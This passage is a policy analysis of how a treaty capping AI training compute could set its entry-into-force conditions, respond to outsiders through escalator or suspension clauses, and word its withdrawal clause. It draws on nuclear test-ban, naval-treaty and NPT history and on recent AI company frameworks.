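Of the 44 states, 35 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the worldwide total to 179 but did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

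Domestic ratification rules can give small groups a veto over a treaty. As Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* notes, American ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so 34 senators can keep it from entering into force for every country. The Senate voted it down in 1999. Progress towards a condition can also be undone, because a state that has ratified can withdraw its consent while it waits for a rival to ratify. Russia did this, arguing that the United States had left the treaty unratified for decades.

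The delay has had practical consequences in the past year. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to hide it from seismic stations. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

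The treaty's monitoring network could not settle the matter. In statements reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the network, said it reliably identifies explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On the day in question it recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart and far below that level. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, examined one of them and could not rule out an earthquake. If it was an explosion, NORSAR estimated its size at 3 to 15 tonnes for an ordinary underground explosion, but possibly several hundred tonnes or more for a muffled one.

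The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only after it enters into force. Because it was not in force, inspectors could not visit within weeks of the 2020 event. Such a visit could have told the two governments much more than one in 2026, which might have found little trace of the event.

The treaty has been of some use. Floyd counted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, as most nuclear powers kept to voluntary moratoriums. How much of this the treaty caused is hard to say, and a government can end a moratorium without notice. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests. AI developers would probably find a voluntary halt harder to keep. The established nuclear powers already had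 working weapons when they stopped testing, whereas an AI company that stops training gives up future products and revenue.

### What the AI drafts provide

The two most detailed draft treaties with a compute cap do little to solve this problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that the treaty enter into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it. Later members would be bound 30 days after they ratify.

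This condition cannot force a treaty on the United States, which could wait to ratify. But China could wait too, and then neither would be sure that the other will be bound. The first to ratify would also have to withdraw models its companies already sell, because Miotti's text prohibits the possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as their development. Two states with no such models could bring the treaty into force without giving anything up, but it would have hardly any effect.

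None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft sets a condition for entry into force, such as how many or which states must ratify. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that any viable agreement needs both the United States and China. But the commentary is not binding, and a court or foreign ministry could not tell from the articles when the limits begin.

The omission matters because other provisions depend on the date of entry into force. Members have 120 days from that date to gather their larger chip clusters into declared facilities. The date also determines which large models count as existing ones that members may keep using. A company that can anticipate the date therefore has a strong reason to finish its largest training run before then. A long wait between signature and entry into force would give every competing company the same incentive.

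### A condition based on computing power

A share of the world's AI computing capacity is the closest equivalent to the emissions shares used in the climate treaties. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 75 percent, China 15 percent and all other states together 10 percent. A state can block the treaty alone if the other states together hold less than the required share. China could therefore block it if the required share were above 85 percent.

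| Share required | United States alone | United States and others, without China (85%) | United States and China (90%) | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Enough | Enough | Enough | United States |
| 80% | Too little | Enough | Enough | United States |
| 88% | Too little | Too little | Enough | United States, China |
| 91% | Too little | Too little | Too little | United States, China, or all the others if they act together |

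Even an 80 percent condition would let the treaty take effect without China. At 70 percent, the United States could bring it into force alone unless the text also required a minimum number of states to join. Only a threshold above 85 percent and no higher than 90 percent would require both countries without requiring any others.

Such a narrow band is fragile because nobody knows the shares precisely, and two governments could sign the same text but disagree about whether it had entered into force. If the central figure in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power corresponds to the 15 percent above and the capacity of all other countries stays fixed, the estimate's 90 percent range puts China's share between about 10 and 23 percent. At the upper end, the United States and the others would have only 77 percent, so the 80 percent condition would give China a veto after all.

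The climate negotiators reduced this danger by fixing the figures in advance. For Kyoto they used 1990 emissions, which no later policy could change. An AI treaty could include a table of shares at the date of signature. States would still have to agree on whether a data centre that an American company operates in the United Arab Emirates counts as Emirati or American. The table would also soon go out of date, although this matters less if ratification takes months rather than years.

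Naming the United States and China avoids most of these arguments, since everyone already knows that the limits are pointless without them. A required share of computing capacity is better suited to bringing in enough of the remaining states without making any single one indispensable. For example, the treaty could enter into force once both powers, and states that hold half of the computing capacity outside them, have ratified it. In the illustration, that half is 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points.

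Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept its ratification as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Drafters could make such an arrangement part of the condition for entry into force. Tlatelolco similarly required inspection agreements with the agency as well as ratifications.

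### Ways around a stalled ratification

The test-ban treaty's negotiators foresaw a delay in its entry into force but chose a weak remedy. Starting three years after the treaty opened for signature, the states that have ratified it can hold conferences and decide by consensus how to speed up ratification, but they cannot change the condition for entry into force. They met for the fourteenth time in September 2025 (Bjertén, *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, 2025). The most recent listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012 (Global Issues, *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty*, 2021).

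An AI treaty could give such a conference the power to drop some requirements, by a vote of the states that have ratified, if the condition is still unmet after, say, eighteen months. But the text would have to protect the core requirements from that vote. If the conference could remove China from the list, the United States would lose the assurance that persuaded it to ratify, and the same is true for China if the United States could be removed.

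#### Waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco let each state declare that it waived the remaining requirements for entry into force, and the treaty then bound that state at once. By April 1969 eleven states had done so, enough to set up the treaty's agency. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver, in 1968 and 1974, so the treaty did not bind them until they waived the requirements in 1994. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002.

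The waiver let willing states start without forcing any state to take a risk. In an AI agreement, it would suit countries such as Canada or Singapore, which could begin inspections among themselves. It would not help much with the rivalry between the United States and China, since neither is likely to waive the other's participation. Drafters could offer paired waivers, which take effect only when a named counterpart makes the same declaration. The United States and China could then both waive the requirement that a third state join.

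#### Provisional application

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty, or parts of it, before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly allows this. In July 1992 the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe began to apply it provisionally while they waited for the last ratifications, which arrived that autumn. Provisional application can also last for decades, as it did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

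The weakness of provisional application is that it is easy to leave. Unless the states agree otherwise, a government can end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, without the notice period that applies to full members. Domestic law may also limit what a government can apply provisionally. An American president could open government facilities to inspectors but would probably need a law from Congress to forbid private companies to train large models.

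It therefore makes sense to apply verification provisionally before the cap takes effect. The test-ban network shows how much can be prepared without a treaty in force. By September 2025 it had 307 certified facilities, and states were already sending data from them to Vienna. But there was no right to visit the site of the 2020 event, and this was central to the dispute over it. A provisional AI regime should include inspections, even if they cover only a few declared data centres at first.

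#### Phased obligations

A treaty can also take effect in stages, with a different condition for each. A chip register and an incident channel could start after a few ratifications, while the compute limit would take effect only once the United States and China had ratified. Scher and colleagues outline a similar sequence, in which the two countries first exchange confidential information and announce large training runs in advance, then test verification methods, and only later accept the full limits.

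Early stages are politically easy and let members gain experience, but they also warn states of what is coming. For the collection of chips, Scher and colleagues consider a schedule that starts with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and extends to those above 10,000 over the next thirty. They note that a state with more time can hide more chips. A government may also agree to the register, collect its rivals' data and never ratify the cap. A state should therefore see other members' declarations only if it makes its own, and should lose access if it announces that it will not continue.

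#### The duty of signatories

Under the Vienna Convention, even a state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. In October 2025 a UN resolution on the test ban urged all states to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, while stressing that this did not have the binding force of a treaty in effect.

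This general duty is too vague for AI. A training run above the future limit would produce weights that still exist when the treaty takes effect, which arguably defeats its purpose, but the company and its government could answer that the treaty explicitly permits the use of older models. A signatory can also end the duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

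A specific standstill clause would leave less room for argument. After signing, each state would allow no training run above a stated size, perhaps the size of the largest run already completed. The clause would lapse on a fixed date if the treaty had not entered into force, so that a state that had stopped larger runs would not wait indefinitely for one that never ratifies. A short interval between the last ratification and entry into force would also help, because a developer could start and finish a large training run in the 180 days that the test-ban treaty allows.

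### After the first day

An entry-into-force condition normally has to be met only once. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The Paris Agreement stayed in force when the United States left in November 2020. If the Senate approved an AI treaty because it required China's ratification, and China withdrew a few years later, the United States would remain bound unless another clause released it.

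## Choosing what follows when an outsider crosses the line

A clause that releases the remaining members has to specify who decides on the release, how far the limit rises and how it comes back down. The table lists the four main responses drafters can choose from, ordered from the strongest release to the weakest.

| Response | Who decides | How far the limit moves | How it comes down again |
|---|---|---|---|
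| Automatic suspension of all limits | Nobody, once the crossing is certain | It disappears for every member | Usually only through a new agreement |
| Matched increase | Nobody, or the experts who measure the outsider's advance | Up to the outsider's level | On a fixed date, or when the outsider stops |
| Suspension by vote | The members together | As far as they agree | It lapses unless they renew it |
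| Individual departure after notice and consultation | The member that feels threatened | As far as that member thinks necessary | Through negotiation |

A member that departs from a limit stays in the treaty, unlike one that withdraws. It may exceed that limit, but it still admits inspectors and follows the other rules.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and experts find that an outsider has trained a model with 5×10²⁴. Automatic suspension would let members train at any scale the next day, while a matched increase would let them train only up to 5×10²⁴. If members had to vote, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ until they agreed to change it. If each member could depart from the limit on its own, the United States might announce a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other members would have a few weeks to persuade it to choose a smaller one.

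Any response should loosen only the cap. Inspections matter more once members are released from it, because each member wants to know how the others use their new freedom. A clause that suspends "all obligations" would also end the inspections.

### Rules that lapsed for everyone at once

The laws of war once contained a strong automatic clause. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on land warfare, which regulated matters such as the treatment of prisoners and the bombardment of towns, applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party. Lawyers call this the general participation clause. Governments did not want their armies to observe rules that one of their enemies had never accepted. The conventions therefore stopped applying once an outsider joined the war, even if it broke none of the rules.

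The condition failed at once in 1914 because Serbia had signed the 1907 convention but had not ratified it. On a strict reading, the convention therefore bound none of the armies, even those that never fought Serbia. The damage was limited because Serbia had ratified the very similar convention of 1899. Defendants at Nuremberg relied on the same clause, but the tribunal answered that by 1939 the rules had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

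A cap on AI training would have no older treaty or custom behind it, so a clause of this kind would leave no limits in place. Diplomats abandoned such clauses. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war stayed in force between its parties even if another state in the war had not joined, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 kept that rule.

Some states gave themselves a narrower release from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and others joined with reservations under which the ban bound them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards an enemy that used such weapons or whose allies did. In practice this turned the ban into a promise not to use the weapons first. The protocol did not forbid possession, so governments could keep stockpiles for retaliation. Many withdrew their reservations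 decades later, after other treaties had banned possession as well.

This solution is hard to apply to AI training. An army can use gas against only one enemy, but once a state trains a larger model in response to an outsider, every other member has to take that model into account. Suspending a rule towards only one outsider is more realistic when the rule covers how models are used. For example, if members had agreed not to use certain existing models in cyber operations, they could lift that rule towards an outsider that attacked them.

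### The naval escalator clauses

The naval treaties between the world wars used the other three responses. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Under Article XXI (official print, National Library of New Zealand), a government was entitled to a conference if it thought any change of circumstances materially affected its naval security, but the powers could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement.

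#### 1930: the threatened member decides

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 went much further. Only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted its Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of this part, so for these ships they were outsiders close to Britain.

Article 21, also in the National Library of New Zealand's print, applied when an outsider's new construction materially affected a member's security "in the opinion of that Party". The member had to tell the other two how much it would add in each category of ship, and why. It could then go ahead without their consent. The other two could increase the same categories proportionately, and were to consult about the situation.

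This was looser than a matched increase, because nothing tied the addition to what the outsider had built. The article had no procedure for returning to the old limit, and it extended the increase to members that the outsider had not threatened. If Britain added destroyers because of France, Japan could add some too, although French destroyers in the Mediterranean were no danger to Japan.

Britain invoked the article in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. This raised its limit about 27 percent above the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. The United States had the same allowance and could also keep 40,000 tons, while Japan, with an allowance of 105,500 tons, could keep about 28,000. All three countries still had a limit, but a higher one. The treaty expired at the end of that year, so there was no test of how the limit would have come down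 again.

#### 1937: larger guns by default

Japan wanted a fleet equal to the British and American ones, and it left the next naval conference in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused. That March, the United States, France and Britain signed a treaty without Japan or Italy. The text, given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, restricted the size and guns of ships but no longer their number.

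Article 4 of the Second London Naval Treaty kept battleships at 35,000 tons and lowered the largest permitted gun from 16 to 14 inches. The limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty had not accepted the smaller gun by 1 April 1937. *Second London Naval Treaty* explains that this condition was aimed at Japan and Italy. Japan refused in March 1937, and the limit returned to 16 inches.

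Members only had to see whether a government had accepted the rule by a given date. They didn't have to vote, judge a threat or find out what was happening in a Japanese shipyard. They also knew the new limit beforehand, since it was the old one from 1922. But the arrangement disadvantaged the member that complied early. Britain had already begun battleships with 14-inch guns and kept those guns, because a change would have delayed the ships. The United States had waited, and armed its next battleships with 16-inch guns.

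An AI treaty could use the same device for a third country whose membership is desirable but not essential. Members might start with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rise to 10²⁵ if that country had not joined within two years. The treaty could then take effect without waiting for that country, and members could calculate their worst case before ratifying.

#### 1938: from 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The limit on battleship size was raised later through diplomacy, as the treaty had no provision for an automatic increase, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. Article 25 let each member depart from the limits if a state outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. The member had to state exactly what it intended to do and why. All members would then consult to try to keep the departure as small as possible. After three months, each was free to exceed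 the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

By early 1938 Britain, France and the United States had heard reports of much larger Japanese battleships but had no proof. In February they asked Tokyo for an assurance that it would keep to the treaty's limits, and warned that they would draw their own conclusions if it gave none. Japan declined. The three governments invoked Article 25 at the end of March, and on 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches.

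They had guessed correctly. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The new limit made up less than half the difference between the old limit and the *Yamato*'s size.

AI negotiators could adapt the question put to Tokyo by letting members that suspect an outsider of a large training run ask about it and set a deadline for the answer. But a government may refuse to answer out of pride or principle, even if it has nothing to hide, so a refusal should open a review and not automatically release members from their commitments.

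#### What remained of the limits

The three navies still showed some restraint in 1938. If their consultation had failed, each could have built ships of any size, but they agreed on a new limit. Britain said it would not go above 40,000 tons for the time being, and France intended to stay at 35,000 as long as no other power on the European continent exceeded that. The three also kept informing each other about their new ships.

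This restraint required little sacrifice, though. The three navies were not building ships to counter one another, and 45,000 tons was probably close to what American planners wanted anyway. The treaty also did not limit the number of ships. In May 1938, while the consultation was still under way, Congress authorized a fleet about 20 percent larger. Japan, which had never accepted the limits, continued as before.

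The treaty also provided for governments to discuss whether they could make battleships or their guns smaller again. Its closing articles, in the National Library of New Zealand's print, called for consultations in the last quarter of 1940 and a conference in 1941. But Article 24 allowed a member at war to suspend its obligations, and Britain did so in September 1939. The 45,000-ton limit had lasted fourteen months, and the conference never met.

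The clause therefore did not restrain Japan and only recorded that the limits had failed. It did preserve a common ceiling and some openness among the members, which was worth having. An AI agreement may not achieve even that, because its two main members, the United States and China, would be rivals. If a third country's training run led them to loosen the cap, each would worry at least as much about what the other did next as about the third country.

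### What AI companies promise about rivals

No state has accepted an escalator clause for AI, but two leading developers have written something similar into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

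That gives each company an individual right to depart, with a minimum it must still meet. As under Article 21, the company judges the threat for itself and has to give reasons. But it requires no consultation and has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves its own.

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's provision applies only if a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's does not require a release.

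A condition like this depends on how large a lead has to be. In September, Anthropic's chief executive applied similar reasoning to countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that companies in democracies slow down together, but only by as much time as they are ahead of authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is always a larger lead. A treaty clause with an undefined lead would have the same weakness, since a member could always claim its own was too small.

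The American lead is hard to measure, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following American laboratories closely, such as training on the output of American models or copying proven methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would therefore slow down too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than many people assume.

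The same mechanism weakens the case for a matched increase. If members respond to an outsider by training larger models, the outsider gets better models to learn from, and its next advance may loosen the limit again.

#### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November both companies published proposals for limits on frontier AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

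The statement makes no exception for a rival or a foreign state that ignores the limits. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But it wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and it does not explain what it would do if others refused them. It also does not mention the provision on rivals in its own Preparedness Framework. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the statement specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. A company could therefore stop complying without invoking an escape clause.

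Amodei (2026) asks for legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. The law could also block the training or use of models that passed capability thresholds, set by an agency, without adequate safeguards. UA.News reports narrow exceptions to the waiting period for safety and compliance work, but none for competition with a rival or a foreign state.

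Amodei's answer to China falls outside these rules. He would hold the outsider back and leave the limit unchanged. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has renewed his call to keep AI chips from China, and also wants Washington to block chipmaking equipment and cut off Chinese remote access to data centres. This would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful.

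Foreign rivals still influence how strict his limits are. He rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Treaty negotiators could usefully ask governments the same question, because an escape clause can reassure a government that fears outsiders but won't help with one that would reject the limits even if everyone joined.

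Whether the proposed law needs an exception depends on how long it would delay companies. If a company waited 90 days after each of three successive models and lost all of that time, it would be nine months behind its original schedule, more than the lead ChinaTalk estimates. The real loss would be smaller, because other work would continue during the wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy. Anthropic has begun to give up some of its lead. It postponed the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, to January, and UA.News reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security progress by then.

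### How an automatic clause can go wrong

An automatic clause lets an outsider change the members' limits without asking them. The outsider can use that power by staying just below the trigger or by deliberately crossing it.

The first is possible when the trigger is higher than the limit. Suppose members may train with up to 10²⁴ FLOP and the treaty releases them when an outsider reaches 10²⁵. An outsider that stops at 9×10²⁴ can use nine times as much computation as any member indefinitely, and the members remain bound. If drafters lower the trigger to the limit, this gap disappears, but an outsider can then cross the trigger at little cost. Renting 1,000 H100s for the 29 days that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes would cost about $1.7 million, at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. If crossing the trigger suspended every limit, an outsider that wanted the United States and China to race again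 could free them to do so for that sum.

A matched increase with a ceiling reduces both problems. The limit rises to the low end of the experts' range for the outsider's run, but never above a maximum that members fixed at signing. With a maximum of 10²⁵ FLOP, the results would be:

| Low estimate of the outsider's largest run | Members' limit under automatic suspension | Members' limit under a matched increase |
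|---|---|---|
| 9×10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP | None | 1.1×10²⁴ |
| 9×10²⁴ FLOP | None | 9×10²⁴ |
| 5×10²⁵ FLOP | None | 10²⁵ |

Every further step by an outsider now raises the members' limit by the same amount, so a small provocation has a small effect and the outsider gains little by stopping just short of a line. In the last row, the outsider has five times as much as the members may use, and the treaty provides no more automatic increases. Members would have to vote on any further increase, act against the outsider or consider withdrawal.

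#### When a member helps the outsider

A member that regrets joining could help an outsider cross the line. MIRI warns that members may secretly work with outsiders, for example by moving research to unmonitored places. An automatic escape clause would make this more attractive, because the member would learn from the work abroad and then be free to repeat it at home.

The MIRI draft prohibits members, their companies and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere. Drafters could add that a member that has given such help stays bound when the others are released. But they would need to define help carefully. A government that ships 10,000 chips to the outsider would clearly count as helping, but a researcher who moves there for a higher salary is a harder case. The penalty would also probably drive the culprit out of the agreement, since the other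 members could train larger models and it could not.

#### What counts as a match

Navies could compare an outsider's tonnage with a limit that was also set in tons. The comparison is harder for AI, because the cap is set in computation, while the best evidence of an outsider's advance is what its model can do.

Suppose an outsider finds a better algorithm and needs only 2×10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would take members 8×10²⁴. Raising the members' limit to 2×10²⁴ would leave them behind, while raising it to 8×10²⁴ would let them catch up. But once they learned the algorithm, the higher limit would let them use four times as much computation as the outsider did. An increase based on capability should therefore expire when members have trained one model at the outsider's level, or when the algorithm becomes known.

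If an outsider steals a member's model, the treaty doesn't need to raise the training limit, because the member still has the original. If the member had locked that model away under the agreement, the treaty only has to let the member use it.

A temporary increase in the cap is also hard to reverse. If the cap rises for a year and then returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, the models that members trained in the meantime still exist. To keep the increase from having permanent effects, the clause could require members to hold these models in monitored facilities and forbid using them to train successors.

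### The thirty-day adjustment in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no clause that loosens the cap when an outsider advances. If an outsider moves towards superintelligence, the coalition is supposed to stop it, first with sanctions, then with cyber operations and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware. The closest thing to a matched increase is the technical body's emergency power to change limits for thirty days when inaction would create a security risk. This power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that members must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. The Executive Council can end a change by objecting.

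The most obvious use is to tighten the rules. After a sudden improvement in algorithms, the technical body might have to lower the cap before the Council could meet. But MIRI's description does not rule out loosening the rules. A government could argue that holding members at 10²⁴ FLOP is a security risk while an outsider trains with 5×10²⁴.

The procedure would be much faster than Article 25's three months, but thirty days is too short for a matched increase. If a restart takes one month to prepare and two to train, as assumed earlier, the permission would lapse as training began. A member that had 5,000 H100s ready on the first day could only just finish a run of 5×10²⁴ FLOP, in 29 days. The rule would therefore favour members that keep a cluster and a team on standby for a breakout, which the agreement should not encourage.

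The American and Chinese vetoes do little harm when the technical body wants a tighter limit, because the existing limit still applies after a veto. But if one of the two countries needs a looser limit, the other can veto it on the first day.

MIRI would also object more fundamentally, because it believes that a single unsafe superintelligence, built anywhere, endangers everyone. In its view, a second developer at the outsider's level adds to the danger and protects nobody. Matching makes sense to a government that mainly fears a rival's advantage in, say, cyber operations. Members with both fears could agree on a ceiling, below which they match the outsider and above which they only try to stop it. The right level for that ceiling would be as uncertain as the right level for the cap.

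To turn the procedure into a matched increase, drafters would need separate rules for loosening and tightening. Tightening could keep the thirty days and the single veto. Loosening would require a certified finding about an outsider and a fixed ceiling, and it would have to last about six months so that members could complete a training run. Only a joint objection by the United States and China could block it. Each country would have to accept in advance that it could not, on its own, stop its main rival from training a larger model, and neither would be likely to sign.

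## Writing the withdrawal clause

If the United States and China cannot agree on rules for loosening the limits, a member that fears an outsider can still leave. The withdrawal clause determines what that member must show, how long it must wait and what it may do afterwards. Drafters usually start from Article X of the NPT, and the central sentence of the MIRI draft's withdrawal article follows it almost word for word.

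### What Article X requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a member leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. The United States and the Soviet Union took most of this wording from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compared the two texts in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* and found that the NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons.

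The words "if it decides" let the departing state decide for itself whether it has grounds to leave. The Soviet Union held that every state could leave any treaty, and feared that a detailed clause would imply that states could leave only on its terms. The United States wanted an express right to withdraw because it expected the Senate to insist on one. The compromise clause begins by recognizing national sovereignty and then sets conditions.

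How much those conditions restrict a state is still disputed. At the 2005 NPT review conference, the American delegation called withdrawal a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the American and Soviet sides, disagreed. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they argued that a member may leave only on the treaty's own terms, and that other states may judge whether its reasons are adequate. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, also held that the right is conditional.

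But Article X gives nobody the power to overrule a state whose reasons for withdrawing are poor. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev think the Council could delay or even prevent a withdrawal. That power would come from the UN Charter, and the Council could use it only after finding a threat to peace.

The negotiators deliberately left "extraordinary events" undefined. In 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a test-ban text whose grounds for leaving included a violation by another member and a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty that might endanger the departing member's security. The second ground pointed to China, which nobody expected to join and which tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any wording that hinted at China, so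 the negotiators replaced the list with "extraordinary events", partly as a discreet way of referring to an outsider.

During the NPT negotiations, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only after a violation or if one state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Nigeria wanted the clause to mention outsiders explicitly, so that a member could leave if another state's failure to join upset the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that such a clause could delay ratification, and Nigeria replaced it with a vaguer reference to important international developments, but the final text contains neither version.

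The tense also matters. The events must "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests, so a future danger may not be enough. Brazil proposed covering circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" those interests, and Nigeria proposed covering events "likely to jeopardize" them, but neither change got into the treaty.

The duty to give reasons also met resistance. Romania argued that the departing government alone should decide what the notice contained. Brazil did not want to involve the Security Council, some of whose members might not belong to the treaty. The Soviet delegate replied that the other members should hear the reasons from the departing state itself. A statement of reasons gives them something specific to dispute and makes a pretext easier to recognize.

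The three months came from the test-ban treaty, and Nielsen and Simpson report no notable objection to them. Other treaties allow more time:

| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All other members | No |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | The depositary governments | No |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All other members and the Security Council | Yes |
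| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other member | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | All other members, the treaty's executive council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, or longer if the state is then at war | The depositary | Yes |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 12 months | The coalition's technical body | No |

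The appendix to Finke's paper gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty sets three. A more serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the MIRI draft omits the NPT's requirement to state reasons, so a member could leave without naming the outsider or the event that alarmed it.

### Whether an outsider's AI advance would qualify

The history of Article X supports a member that leaves because of an outsider. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the negotiators mainly had in mind violations by members and acts by states outside the treaty, and gave little thought to a state that leaves when neither has happened.

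The wording is less helpful. In an agreement to limit AI training, a foreign training run far above the limit clearly relates to the subject matter. A foreign fleet of armed drones may be the more immediate threat, but it does not clearly relate to the subject matter if the drones are controlled by small models that members are also allowed to train. Drafters can settle some of these cases by stating in the preamble whether the agreement is only about superintelligence or also about military uses of AI.

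The past tense creates a timing problem, because an outsider that has just begun to build a gigawatt data centre has not yet trained anything. A threatened member could argue that the construction already endangers it, but that depends on a forecast that other members may not share. Brazil's "may arise" would settle the dispute in the departing state's favour, but it would also let a state leave over almost any foreign construction project.

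If the clause allows withdrawal only after an "extraordinary" event, members may struggle to justify leaving because an outsider exceeded a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. If they knew when they joined that several outsiders could exceed it, they could hardly call it extraordinary when one did. A sudden change in the outsider's position, such as the theft of a leading model, would be a better reason to withdraw.

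The test-ban negotiators discussed another ground for withdrawal that fits AI well: a nuclear explosion that nobody could attribute. Members of an AI agreement might suffer cyberattacks by a model clearly more capable than any they are allowed to train, without knowing who built it. They would have a strong case that something extraordinary had happened, but they could not name an outsider responsible for it.

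An AI agreement could keep the NPT's general phrase, "extraordinary events", and add examples. One example might be a certified finding that an outsider has a more capable model than members may train, which would always count as an extraordinary event. To withdraw for any other reason, a state would have to justify its decision in writing, with evidence. It would still decide for itself, but a pretext would be harder to defend. Describing the event in terms of capability would also avoid the difficulty that troubled Gromyko, since it names no country.

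### North Korea's two notices

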